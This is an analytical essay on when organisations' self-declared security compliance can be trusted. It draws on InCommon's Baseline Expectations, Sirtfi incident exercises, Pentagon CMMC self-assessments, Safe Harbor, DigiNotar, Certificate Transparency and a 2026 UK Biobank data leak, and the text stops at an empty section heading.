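The committee that oversaw the audits concluded that setting a low minimum standard for the whole federation was more important than certifying a few members to a high one. It drafted the minimum rules in 2016 and took comments for about a year. The rules, called Baseline Expectations, became part of every member's contract on 15 June 2018, and members had until 14 December to comply. The committee renamed itself the Community Trust and Assurance Board and took charge of the rules.

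They fit on a page. A university's identity provider must

- operate with the authority of the whole organisation
- be trusted enough that the organisation uses it for its own systems
- follow generally accepted security practices
- have accurate and complete metadata, including technical, administrative and security contacts, a logo and a link to a privacy policy.

Service operators have similar duties on security and metadata. They must also protect users' privacy and not pass their data to third parties without permission. As the federation's operator, InCommon accepted its own duties, including keeping the metadata authentic.

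One clever requirement is that a university use the same login for its own systems, which Barton and colleagues compare to eating your own dog food. If the accounts it vouches for to outsiders also open its payroll and student records, the university has reason to protect them whatever it has promised anyone else. An outside service benefits from that self-interest without having to inspect anything.

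Members now had to meet a standard, whereas the POP had required them to publish their practices. Service operators no longer had to read about each university's practices, because all the universities had accepted the same duties. InCommon could check each of some 4,900 systems once against a single list, instead of the millions of pairwise comparisons the old approach had implied. REFEDS later wrote an international version for all research and education federations, *Identity Federation Baseline Expectations*, which adds a duty to respond in good time to operational problems.

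Introducing even this modest list took a lot of work. InCommon's conference presentation *From Transparency to Practice* (2019) describes the rules as the first mandatory ones in the federation's 15-year history and puts the preparation at 700 to 1,000 hours. About half of the organisations complied voluntarily before the official transition began. Two consultants, InCommon's staff and board members then spent six months and about 1,500 hours contacting the rest one by one, and changes to the registration software took another 100 hours. Excluding the members' own time, this comes to roughly three hours per member, about as long as reading six or seven POPs at the rate assumed above.

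When InCommon wrote to members with incomplete metadata in the summer of 2018, most of the effort went into finding someone to talk to. About 11% replied. The federation had relied on published information for years, but some of the addresses were missing or wrong. Other contacts had left, weren't paying attention, or didn't think they had the authority to act. Many organisations fixed their entries without replying, but just over 200 neither replied nor fixed anything.

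### Disputes and removal

InCommon's *Processes to Maintain Baseline Expectations* sets out what happens when a member falls short. The routine for bad metadata is mostly automatic:

1. InCommon e-mails every listed contact twice a year and monitors the listed web links.
2. If a contact doesn't reply within two weeks, or a link stays broken that long, InCommon sends a reminder.
3. It then writes twice to a senior manager, and if necessary telephones up to three times.
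4. If that fails, it publishes the case and the member's contact details, so that other members can try to reach someone.
5. After 30 more days, it alters the faulty entry or removes it.

A member that suspects another of poor practice can start a dispute. The two members first try to settle it between themselves, then with help from InCommon's staff, and finally before the Community Trust and Assurance Board. The board can recommend removal to InCommon's steering committee, which decides.

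Removal is a severe penalty because once a university's entry disappears from the metadata, its users can't log in anywhere through the federation. A member can return after fixing the problem.

Both procedures depend on what others can see. A script can detect an empty field, but a dispute requires a member with grounds for complaint, and partners seldom see how a university patches its servers or protects its passwords. They may well learn of bad practice only after it has harmed them.

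### What 100% adherence measured

In October 2019, InCommon reported 100% adherence to Baseline Expectations. By its count, only 54% of systems had complied a year earlier. The federation had 4,910 registered systems in October 2019, according to *Baseline Expectations 2 Implementation Reaches Important Milestone* (Wu, 2023).

The plan that contains the earlier count also defines the term. An organisation "meets BE" when it has supplied contact addresses, a logo link and a privacy policy link for each of its systems. InCommon adds that complete metadata is the only part of the rules the community can measure. The other duties applied to everyone by contract, but they did not enter into the percentage:

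| Duty | What InCommon could check | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate metadata | Whether the member had filled in the required fields | Whether the named contact would answer |
| Organisational authority | Whether the organisation had signed the participation agreement | Whether its leadership took any interest in the login system |
| Use of the same login at home | Nothing routinely | Which of its own systems the organisation opened with it |
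| Generally accepted security practices | Nothing routinely | Patching, monitoring and the protection of passwords and keys |
| No sharing of users' data without permission | Nothing routinely | What the service did with the data after each login |

After 2019 a developer could expect the researcher's university to have listed a security contact, but the 100% figure did not show that anyone had updated the university's login server. Even a person would find it hard to check whether a member follows "generally accepted security practices", because members first have to agree on what the phrase covers. InCommon has a separate procedure for settling such questions by consensus.

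Reaching 100% was still a real achievement within those limits, because InCommon removed few entries to get there. Its removal log lists only nine deletions, in July and September 2019. Five were systems no longer in use, and a sixth belonged to a college that was leaving the federation. One company got its entry back in October after updating it. Nearly all the improvement since 2018 must have come from members who corrected their records or withdrew old systems themselves.

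The maintenance procedure, which InCommon was already citing in 2019, called for e-mails to contacts every six months. But when InCommon announced automatic checks in November 2023, it said it had not historically written to these contacts directly and had checked links only when a member submitted them. For about four years, then, adherence seems to have meant only that a record looked correct when someone submitted it.

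### Version 2

InCommon's *Baseline Expectations for Trust in Federation* (2020), the second version of the rules, adds three requirements. All systems must encrypt their connections using current encryption. Identity providers must supply an error page where services can send users they have turned away. Every member must comply with Sirtfi, the framework for handling security incidents.

Encryption was the first security practice that InCommon could test for itself. Anyone who connects to a server can see how it encrypts the connection, so testing doesn't require the owner's permission or paperwork. Bantz, a board member, explained in 2021 that the board used a public test by SSL Labs that grades servers, and accepted an "A" as sufficient. He added that members with a lower grade could reduce the risk in other ways, at least temporarily. According to Wu, 58% of services earned an A in spring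 2021, and more than 80% did by early 2023. Software vendors improve their defaults over time, which may have contributed to the rise, but it is still the best evidence in InCommon's record that a common rule changed members' practices as well as their written statements.

Overall compliance rose faster than that. Bantz put it at about 10% of systems when InCommon announced the new version in February 2021, and Wu reports more than 98% by January 2023. The 2023 figure evidently includes many services without an A, because the board tolerated some lower grades and servers that the test could not scan.

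The last stage of enforcement shows that a federation is reluctant to remove a member that others depend on. InCommon deleted 30 systems on 12 December 2022. InCommon's *Appendix B* (2022) records recommendations from a month earlier to remove 33. Owners had confirmed that 31 of those were out of use or being phased out. Only two were apparently live services with poor encryption whose owners did not respond.

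Another 95 systems lacked only the statement that they complied with Sirtfi, and InCommon kept them all to avoid interrupting service. Demco Software had 44 of them, BoardEffect 19 and Microsoft three. BoardEffect had registered a separate service for each customer, so removing them would have locked out customers who were not at fault. InCommon reasoned that the participation agreement already bound these organisations to Sirtfi. It froze their entries, so they could not publish changes until they made the statement. This gave InCommon some leverage, because most organisations eventually need to replace a key or an address.

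An AI developer could face the same problem if it had to cut off a large university over one missing document. A penalty that also affects many innocent users is hard to apply, and members can predict this.

InCommon has since turned to keeping its members' earlier statements accurate. Its 2023 announcement says an honest statement can become false when encryption that was safe last year becomes unsafe, when a university hands work to an outside contractor, or when the employee who knew what the organisation had promised leaves. In addition to the automatic checks on addresses and links, InCommon planned to have members attest every year, starting in 2024, that each of their systems still met the rules. This should catch what members have forgotten, but a member that is wrong about its own security will probably repeat the error every year.

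The minimum has not risen much beyond this. Version 2 does not require multi-factor login, though InCommon (2021) asked in slides for the steering committee whether it should have. Bantz expected a third version to take up multi-factor login and identity assurance. By July 2024 the board had moved towards best practices that members would not strictly have to follow (minutes in InCommon, *CTAB Call July 23, 2024*, 2024). Rules that bind every member have to suit the weakest one the federation wants to keep, and a small college with two technicians can't do what a large research university can.

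### Sirtfi under exercise conditions

REFEDS has worked on the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi) since 2014 to solve a problem specific to federations. A thief who steals one university account may use it at twenty services in several countries, and no central authority can order all the services' operators to cooperate. Sirtfi therefore relies on each organisation's own declarations.

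The second version of REFEDS's *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* groups the declarations under operational security, incident response, traceability and rules for users. Traceability means keeping enough records to reconstruct what an account did. The organisation assesses itself, and its claim then appears in its metadata, where any service can read it. According to REFEDS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the framework sets no requirements for how well an organisation knows its users, so a Sirtfi member may be unable to name the person behind a stolen account.

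Software can confirm that an organisation claims to follow the SIRTFI incident-response framework, but only a staged or real incident can show whether the claim is true. InCommon began staging incidents in 2022. In *SIRTFI Exercise Planning Working Group End of 2022 After Action Report*, Lewis (2022) reports that 17 organisations volunteered. The organisers dropped two because of incomplete forms and similar problems, and five more because their named contacts stopped responding.

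That left ten organisations, including the NIH, the publisher Elsevier and several universities. The organisers first e-mailed each one's published security contact and asked for an acknowledgement. Most replied within a few hours. One organisation discovered that it had published the wrong address. Another's address fed messages into a ticketing system whose alerts didn't work, so nobody saw them. Both fixed the fault before the main exercise.

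Ten organisations are too few to estimate a fault rate for the whole federation from the two faults found. But these ten had volunteered, knew that a test was coming and had people who answered e-mail, so the average member is unlikely to do better. A metadata check would have missed both faults because the security contact fields were filled in, whereas sending one message to each address was enough to find them.

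Sixteen organisations, including the Australian federation and New Zealand's research network, took part in the 2023 Sirtfi exercise. About half remembered to tell InCommon's security staff about the simulated breach. The operator needs these reports because it may be the only party that hears from several victims and can connect what they report. Some teams searched for a security contact by organisation name and reached the wrong people, since a large university may have several registered systems with different contacts. Lewis (2023), in *SIRTFI Exercise Working Group End of 2023 Report*, also records a security team that knew nothing about the identity management side before the exercise. Evidently, a university's login staff can assert Sirtfi in the metadata even when the people who would have to act on it have never heard of the federation.

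Thirteen teams took part in a fourth exercise in November 2025. In the scenario, activists recruited a graduate student, broke into a medical research project that was comparing two large language models, and tampered with the models. *In Federation Security Incidents, You Alone Are Not Enough* (Lewis, 2025) reports that teams were reluctant to share information outside their own organisations. They also interpreted the standard confidentiality labels on incident reports differently, which sometimes kept critical facts from teams that needed them.

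Roy and Boateng (2026), in *Bridging Federated Incident Response Gaps Through InCommon's SIRTFI Exercise*, conclude that asserting compliance with Sirtfi does not automatically build operational trust. They recommend more exercises, and participants in each round have also asked for more. An exercise takes a team a few days, probably far less work than the Silver audit required of a university. But it tests only whether people answer and cooperate, which a team can do well even if its servers are insecure. InCommon plans the next exercise for November 2026.

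## When a self-declaration can be believed

InCommon's record can't show how many of its members made false statements about their security, because hardly anyone checked the statements against the servers. People in other fields have checked such statements. US defence contractors score their own cybersecurity, and government assessors have rescored some of them. American companies that handle Europeans' personal data declare that they follow certain privacy principles, and researchers and regulators have checked whether they do.

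Some simple arithmetic helps in reading the results. The figures under the next two headings are illustrative.

### When lying pays

A laboratory that falsely claims to meet a security standard saves the cost of meeting it, and it pays a penalty only if someone catches it. If it cares only about money, the false claim pays when

cost saved > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose the laboratory saves $200,000 and the penalty is $1 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000, so lying leaves the laboratory $100,000 better off on average. Lying stops paying when the chance of detection reaches

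$200,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 20%.

A penalty of $10 million would lower that threshold to 2%, but only for a laboratory that could pay it. A company with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its threshold never falls below 40%.

Detection also involves several steps. Someone has to look, recognise the falsehood, find proof, and persuade a regulator or partner to act. If each step succeeds half the time, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%, which is far too low to deter this laboratory.

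The formula doesn't cover honest mistakes, because an administrator who misunderstands a requirement and ticks the box isn't weighing costs against penalties. A larger penalty changes her answer only if it makes her reread the requirement.

### How much a claim should change the reader's mind

Suppose a developer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 comply with its security standard. All 600 say that they comply, and 380 of the other 400 (95%) falsely say the same. Of the 980 applicants who claim to comply, 600 do, or about 61%, which is barely more than the 60% the developer would have estimated without the declarations.

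Suppose instead that an assessor checks all 1,000, and passes 95% of the 600 who comply and wrongly passes 10% of the 400 who don't. Then 570 compliers and 40 others pass, so about 93% of those who pass comply.

| Evidence | Compliers who have it | Others who have it | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Declaration that almost anyone will make | 600 | 380 | 61% |
| Declaration that only a fifth of non-compliers dare to make | 600 | 80 | 88% |
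| Passed check | 570 | 40 | 93% |

The third row connects the two calculations. A declaration is informative to the extent that people who don't comply refrain from making it. If the chance of detection and the penalty are high enough to deter most of them from declaring falsely, a declaration alone is nearly as good as a check, and much cheaper.

Passing a check is weaker evidence of compliance when compliance is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants complied, the same check would pass 95 of them and 90 of the 900 that didn't, so an applicant that passed would have only a slightly better than even chance of being compliant.

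### Defence contractors mark their own work

Many US defence contractors hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Their contracts oblige them to protect it by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that meets all of them scores 110 and loses points for each one it misses, down to a minimum of −203.

The contractor calculates this score itself and enters it in a government database. According to the consultancy ITG, the Pentagon's method assigns only low confidence to such scores. For a "medium" assessment, government assessors read the contractor's security plan, which has to explain how the contractor meets each requirement. For a "high" assessment, they also examine evidence and watch demonstrations.

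For years there was little checking. In a 2022 audit of academic and research contractors, the DoD Inspector General found that contracting officers had not verified whether the contractors met the standard.

Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall* (2022) reports that Nick DelRosso, of the Pentagon's contractor assessment centre, gave a talk comparing the scores of 16 contractors before and after a medium assessment. The contractors had given themselves an average of 56 points, while the assessors gave them −58.

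Sixteen companies can't represent the whole industry, and the assessors may have picked ones they already doubted. They also graded written plans, so a company with decent security but a poor plan would have scored badly, and the 114-point gap partly reflects bad paperwork. Still, having a proper plan was one of the requirements these contractors were supposed to have met.

DelRosso also found that contractors nobody had assessed yet began to revise their own scores after the Pentagon announced in March 2022 that it would start doing medium assessments. More than 150 scores fell by over 100 points, and one contractor went from a perfect score to the worst possible one. Other scores rose considerably.

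The deterrence formula would predict this, since the announcement raised the chance of detection. But DelRosso's team suspected many contractors had misunderstood the requirements, and a coming inspection is also a good reason to read them properly. For example, DelRosso said contractors often thought they needed multi-factor authentication only when connecting to an outside system, when the rule covers all network access. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, rank multi-factor authentication second among the requirements contractors most often failed, after government-validated encryption. The list also includes scanning for vulnerabilities and testing the response to an incident.

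An organisation can also mislead itself. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits private assessors for the Pentagon, had to meet the same standard and admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It blames a conflict of interest found in most organisations, where technical staff who report a weakness to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor work. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, but its admission is more believable because it makes the organisation look bad.

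More recent figures come mainly from surveys. The consulting firm CyberSheath asked 302 contractors about their scores, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the average reported score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026. From 2024 to 2026, the share who were highly confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% to 65%. Contractors may have improved their security while also learning how much the standard requires. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the companies had annual revenues of $500,000 to $1 million, so the survey did not include large contractors.

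Of the surveyed companies that had gone through an outside assessment, 63% passed at the first attempt. Contractors normally choose when to book an assessment and pay for it themselves, so these companies had presumably prepared, yet more than a third still failed. Contractors that have never faced an assessor would probably do worse. A contractor's confidence in its own score is also weak evidence that the score is right. In another 2026 survey, reported by MeriTalk, 96% of contractors believed their score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current score on file.

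### Certification, then a pause

The Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to address unreliable scores, and simplified it in 2021. Contractors with the least sensitive information would continue to assess themselves. Most with controlled unclassified information would need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the Pentagon expected 35% of the defence industry to need this outside assessment and only 2% to qualify to assess themselves at the same level.

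The final CMMC rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), barred contractors from winning a contract unless they had a current CMMC status at the required level. Self-assessments became compulsory for new contracts from 10 November 2025, and certificates were to follow a year later.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. The programme now relies on self-assessments and what *About CMMC*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), calls "select government-led assessments". On 3 September the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts too. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee about the programme's costs. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports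 that a task force had by then outlined some short- and medium-term changes.

The Pentagon's main reason for the pause was cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the Small Business Administration's estimates, which are $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The $205,200 difference is only a rough estimate of what the outside assessment costs, because the two figures may cover different kinds of business. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the money goes to meeting and documenting the standard, which contractors still have to do.

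A dishonest contractor saves that same amount. With a saving of $388,600 and a penalty of $1 million, the chance of detection would have to reach 39% to deter it. For very small companies, the saving may be closer to the illustrative figure above. A witness at the November hearing said that his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. He wanted the government to keep the standard but mark sensitive information more carefully, so that fewer companies would have to meet it.

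Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, raised another objection in September: "Compliance doesn't equal security." She called compliance a check at one point in time. This is true of certificates, but at least as true of the self-assessments her department kept. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment had already failed and that the Pentagon could not build a large enough inspection service of its own. It counts about 2,000 contractors that have obtained certificates since early 2025.

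Some demand for certificates may survive without a government rule. Redspin, which sells these assessments, surveyed contractors after the suspension. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), only 23.3% of the main contractors surveyed said they were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers, and 39.5% were undecided. Contractors with an interest in certification were probably more likely to answer, but a large manufacturer has its own reasons to want a supplier checked before sending it drawings.

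### The price of a false score

A false self-assessment can still bring legal penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's losses plus a fine for each claim. Someone who reports the fraud can receive a share of what the government recovers. This gives people who already know the truth, such as a security officer whose warnings the company ignored, a reason to report it.

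Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they billed the government for almost seven years while knowing they fell short of its security rules. The alleged faults included missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unsuitable cloud service. The Justice Department did not allege a particular breach, so the settlement concerned the state of the companies' security and their reports about it.

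The government's 2025 case against MORSECORP, a smaller contractor, shows how long a false score can last. The company gave itself 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142. The company corrected the score in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, and later settled for $4.6 million. The consultant's independent check had found the error, but the result went only to the company.

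Universities have settled too. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024, and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the Georgia Institute of Technology, paid $875,000 in 2025. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Former members of the university's security team brought the case.

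These are settlements of allegations, and they come from the few cases in which an insider complained or prosecutors took an interest, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all scores are false. They suggest that the chance of a penalty is low. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) counted at least five investigations in an Inspector General's report, while the government estimates that more than 100,000 small businesses face CMMC's costs. If the chance of detection were 1%, it would take a penalty of $20 million to deter a company from reporting a false score to save $200,000, which is more than ILC paid.

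### Safe Harbor and its successors

Companies that transfer personal data out of Europe have made simpler declarations, and for longer. European law restricts such transfers to countries that protect the data adequately. From 2000, an American company could receive the data by joining Safe Harbor, which required it to declare each year to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. The department published a list of members. Because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceiving consumers, it could act against a company that broke its word.

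In 2008 Chris Connolly, of the Australian consultancy Galexia, checked the whole list. It had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members after he removed duplicates and lapsed entries. He judged that only 348 of these (31%) met the scheme's most basic requirements. He also found 206 organisations that claimed on their websites to be members when they weren't.

Connolly examined every entry, so he did not have the sampling problem of the defence figures. But he could see only what companies published, such as their privacy policies and complaints procedures. He could not tell what they did with the data, and they might have treated it better or worse than their policies suggested.

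Anyone with a web browser could spot a false claim of membership by checking the public list, but for years such claims had almost no consequences. The FTC brought its first cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began, and brought 39 in total. In November 2013, the European Commission estimated that about 10% of the companies claiming membership were not current members. In January 2014, the FTC settled with 12 companies, including BitTorrent and three American football teams, that had kept claiming to be certified after their certification lapsed.

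None of the 12 companies paid a fine. They promised not to make such claims again and faced fines only if they broke that promise. In the deterrence formula, the first penalty is therefore close to zero apart from legal fees and embarrassment, so companies would gain from false claims however easy they were to detect. Many of the companies had probably just forgotten to renew. A reminder would have fixed those cases, but someone had to be responsible for sending it.

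The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. It did so mainly because of American government surveillance, not because of false declarations by companies.

Privacy Shield had stricter supervision. The Department of Commerce reviewed applications before listing a company and looked for false claims of membership. By 2019 it was also spot-checking about 30 members a month. In its review that year, the European Commission complained that these checks tended to cover formalities, such as whether the contact person replied and whether the privacy policy was online. InCommon's checks of its members had much the same limits.

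The FTC continued to bring cases, accusing RagingWire, a data-centre company, of advertising its membership for months after the membership lapsed in January 2018. Under the settlement, the company had to hire an outside assessor if it wanted to take part again.

The current scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023 and still relies on annual self-certification. At its first review, in 2024, the Commission counted more than 2,800 member companies and few complaints. The low number of complaints is only somewhat reassuring, because a customer in Lyon can't see what a company in Ohio does with her data and so would rarely know of a violation to report.

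### Auditors with customers to keep

Both histories are good evidence for outside checks. But the 93% in the table above depended on the assessor passing only 10% of the applicants who didn't comply, and an assessor who needs the applicant's repeat business may pass many more.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers chose each factory's auditor, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

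Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. Computer security is also harder to measure than smoke, so a security assessor has more room to be generous.

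CMMC's assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the contractors they assess pay them. The programme has some protection against this. Etactics reports that The Cyber AB handed the certification of individual assessors to a separate organisation, because international standards bar an accreditation body from services that could compromise its impartiality. This separates the accreditor from the people it supervises, but contractors still pay for their own assessments. The number of first-time failures nevertheless suggests that assessors don't simply sell certificates.

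Certificates can also stay in use after the checks behind them have lapsed. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, including one for Safe Harbor, and told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks over about six years. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Ben Edelman had already found, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Lax certification seems to have attracted the companies that most needed to look respectable.

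CMMC assessments take place every three years, and in between a contractor only has to state each year that it still complies. More frequent assessments would help but would add to the costs that led the Pentagon to suspend the programme.

### DigiNotar

The worst failures occur when auditors check the wrong things. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues certificates confirming that a website's public key belongs to its web address. When someone visits their bank's site, their browser checks this certificate. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 any one of them could issue a certificate for any site. One careless authority could therefore endanger the users of banks and e-mail services that had no dealings with it.

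Independent auditors had certified DigiNotar against the European standard for certificate issuers. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network, and on 10 July he issued himself a certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public about the break-in.

Someone then used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. The interception came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome gave the warning because it had a built-in list of the genuine keys for Google's own sites, a protection that almost no other website had.

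The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated and found 531 false certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate for Google. DigiNotar's critical servers were all in one network domain, which had a weak administrator password. Its public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. An auditor could have found any of these faults by looking at the machines, but audits under the European standard dealt largely with policies and procedures, which DigiNotar had.

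Browser makers withdrew their trust in DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. The penalty was severe, but it came too late to protect the people whose e-mail someone had already read.

### Certificate Transparency

Google's engineers responded with a system that made it harder to hide a false certificate. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the design of Certificate Transparency in 2013. It works like this:

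1. The authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, in which its operator promises to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day.
3. The website presents these receipts along with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
4. The owner of a web address, or a service working for it, searches the logs for certificates that it never requested.

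The logs must also be hard to falsify. A log's software computes a short fingerprint of every certificate, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains for the whole log. Changing or deleting any old entry would change that final fingerprint. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes about one fingerprint per round of pairing, or about 30 for a log of a billion certificates.

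An operator could still cheat by showing one version of the log to its victim and another to everyone else. Monitors therefore need to compare the final fingerprints they receive.

The system worked before it was compulsory for most certificates. In September 2015 Google noticed in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first said that it had issued 23 improper test certificates. Google and others found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec revised its count to 164 for existing websites and 2,458 for unregistered addresses. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018.

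Certificate Transparency logs help only if someone reads them, and they do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. Starting in February 2024, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet service run by the American company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that it should have been watching more closely.

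Unlike a university's published description of its practices, which may be false, the log contains the certificates that an authority actually issued. The one party that knows for certain whether a certificate was authorised can easily check it there. Much of what matters in computer security leaves no such record. For example, an outsider could not log a university's careless storage of passwords.

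### When a declaration is enough

The example of the 1,000 applicants also shows how much damage a bad admission must do before a check is worth its cost. A developer would admit 380 applicants who don't comply if it accepted declarations, but 40 if it relied on the check, so the check prevents 340 bad admissions. At $50,000 per applicant, checking all 1,000 costs $50 million. The check is therefore worth its cost if a bad admission does more than about $147,000 of damage on average, ignoring the 30 compliant applicants it wrongly turns away. If the average damage is lower, the developer would do better to accept the declarations, even though some are false.

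Repeated dealings make declarations more reliable, because a liar who gets caught also loses future business. Suppose a partner would save $20,000 by lying but would lose a relationship worth $300,000 if caught. A 7% chance of detection is enough to deter that partner, even without a fine. The threat of ending the relationship works best when breaches are visible and the other side can leave without much harm to itself or to bystanders. InCommon found expulsion difficult when one company's systems served many innocent customers.

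University access to online journals comes close to the ideal. The publisher lets in anyone the university says is a member, and a few unauthorised readers cost it very little. If an account starts downloading thousands of articles an hour, the publisher can detect it, block the account, and suspend access for the whole campus if the university does nothing. The university will want its access back by the next morning, so it will usually find the culprit.

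The publisher has less protection against a university that leaves former students' accounts open for years. The former students' downloads look the same as anyone else's, so the publisher can't see the breach and has no reason to threaten anyone.

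## Research data shared under contract

A leak of medical records can harm people for the rest of their lives, yet the institutions that hold them have shared them with thousands of laboratories, largely in return for signed promises. In April 2026, UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, found some of its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. Its Oversight Committee investigated, and the resulting report (UK Biobank, 2026) shows in unusual detail where the promises failed.

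### From application to access

Research data are "controlled" when only approved applicants can get them. Most large collections follow similar steps:

1. A researcher describes a project, and staff or a committee decide whether it suits the purposes for which people gave their data.
2. She names everyone who will work on it.
3. Her institution signs a contract and becomes answerable for what those people do.
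4. She downloads the data, or logs in to a platform where she can analyse them but may not take them away.

To get access to UK Biobank's data, an institution must have a record of health research and operate from a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The institution then signs a Material Transfer Agreement, which forbids it to pass the data to anyone else. Every year it declares that it still complies and has registered everyone with access. UK Biobank calls these annual declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight.

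It also gathers some evidence itself by comparing published papers with the approved project, and their authors with the list of registered researchers. This can expose a scientist who departs from her proposal, but a sale of the data is unlikely to appear in a paper.

Since 25 January 2025, the NIH has required researchers who apply for its controlled human genomic data, or renew their access, to attest that the systems they use meet NIST SP 800-171, the computer security standard for defence contractors. Researchers abroad can use an international equivalent. The NIH accepts the institution's own assessment, which is a weakness given how far defence contractors' scores fell when assessors checked them.

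### Approvals that travel with the login

A geneticist may need data from several collections, each of which requires its own approval. GA4GH Passports, a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, lets her carry those approvals from one system to another through a federated login. A passport is a bundle of "visas", which are signed statements about the researcher. When a data access committee approves her project, its system issues a visa that names the dataset and has an expiry date. When she later logs in with her university account, a service called a broker collects her visas and passes them to the platform that holds the data. The platform opens the dataset if the signatures are valid, the visas haven't expired, and the issuer is one it accepts. NIH's login service issues passports of this kind.

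Other visas cover a researcher's affiliation, her standing as a genuine researcher, the terms she has accepted and the other accounts she owns. A visa can also record who made the claim: the researcher herself, a colleague, a computer system, an official who signs for her institution, or a data access committee. A platform can therefore reject an affiliation she declared herself but accept the same affiliation from the official.

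But a visa is tied to an account, so anyone who gets into the researcher's account can use her approvals, just as they could use her university's assertion. Borrowed accounts were central to what UK Biobank found in April, although its platform had its own approval system.

### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank looked at more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or already public statistics, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants.

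The records contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers. They could include a person's gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

UK Biobank's analysts could use the participant identifiers in a leaked file to identify the project that had received them, sometimes from a screenshot alone. In the first case, a listing described data on all 500,000 participants. The seller sent screenshots to staff posing as a buyer, and the analysts traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had admitted using a registered colleague's login to export the data.

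A contractor obtained an extract from another seller, and the analysts traced the extract to Tongji Hospital. The project leader there blamed a temporary employee, also unregistered, who had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

The screenshot in the remaining listing contained identifiers from a joint project of Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing hospital contacted the seller and reviewed a dataset, but UK Biobank found that this dataset came from a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. When the committee reported in June, nobody had explained how the first project's identifiers got into the listing. By then UK Biobank had banned both hospitals in the joint project, though it may reconsider the bans when the investigation ends.

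### How the data left the platform

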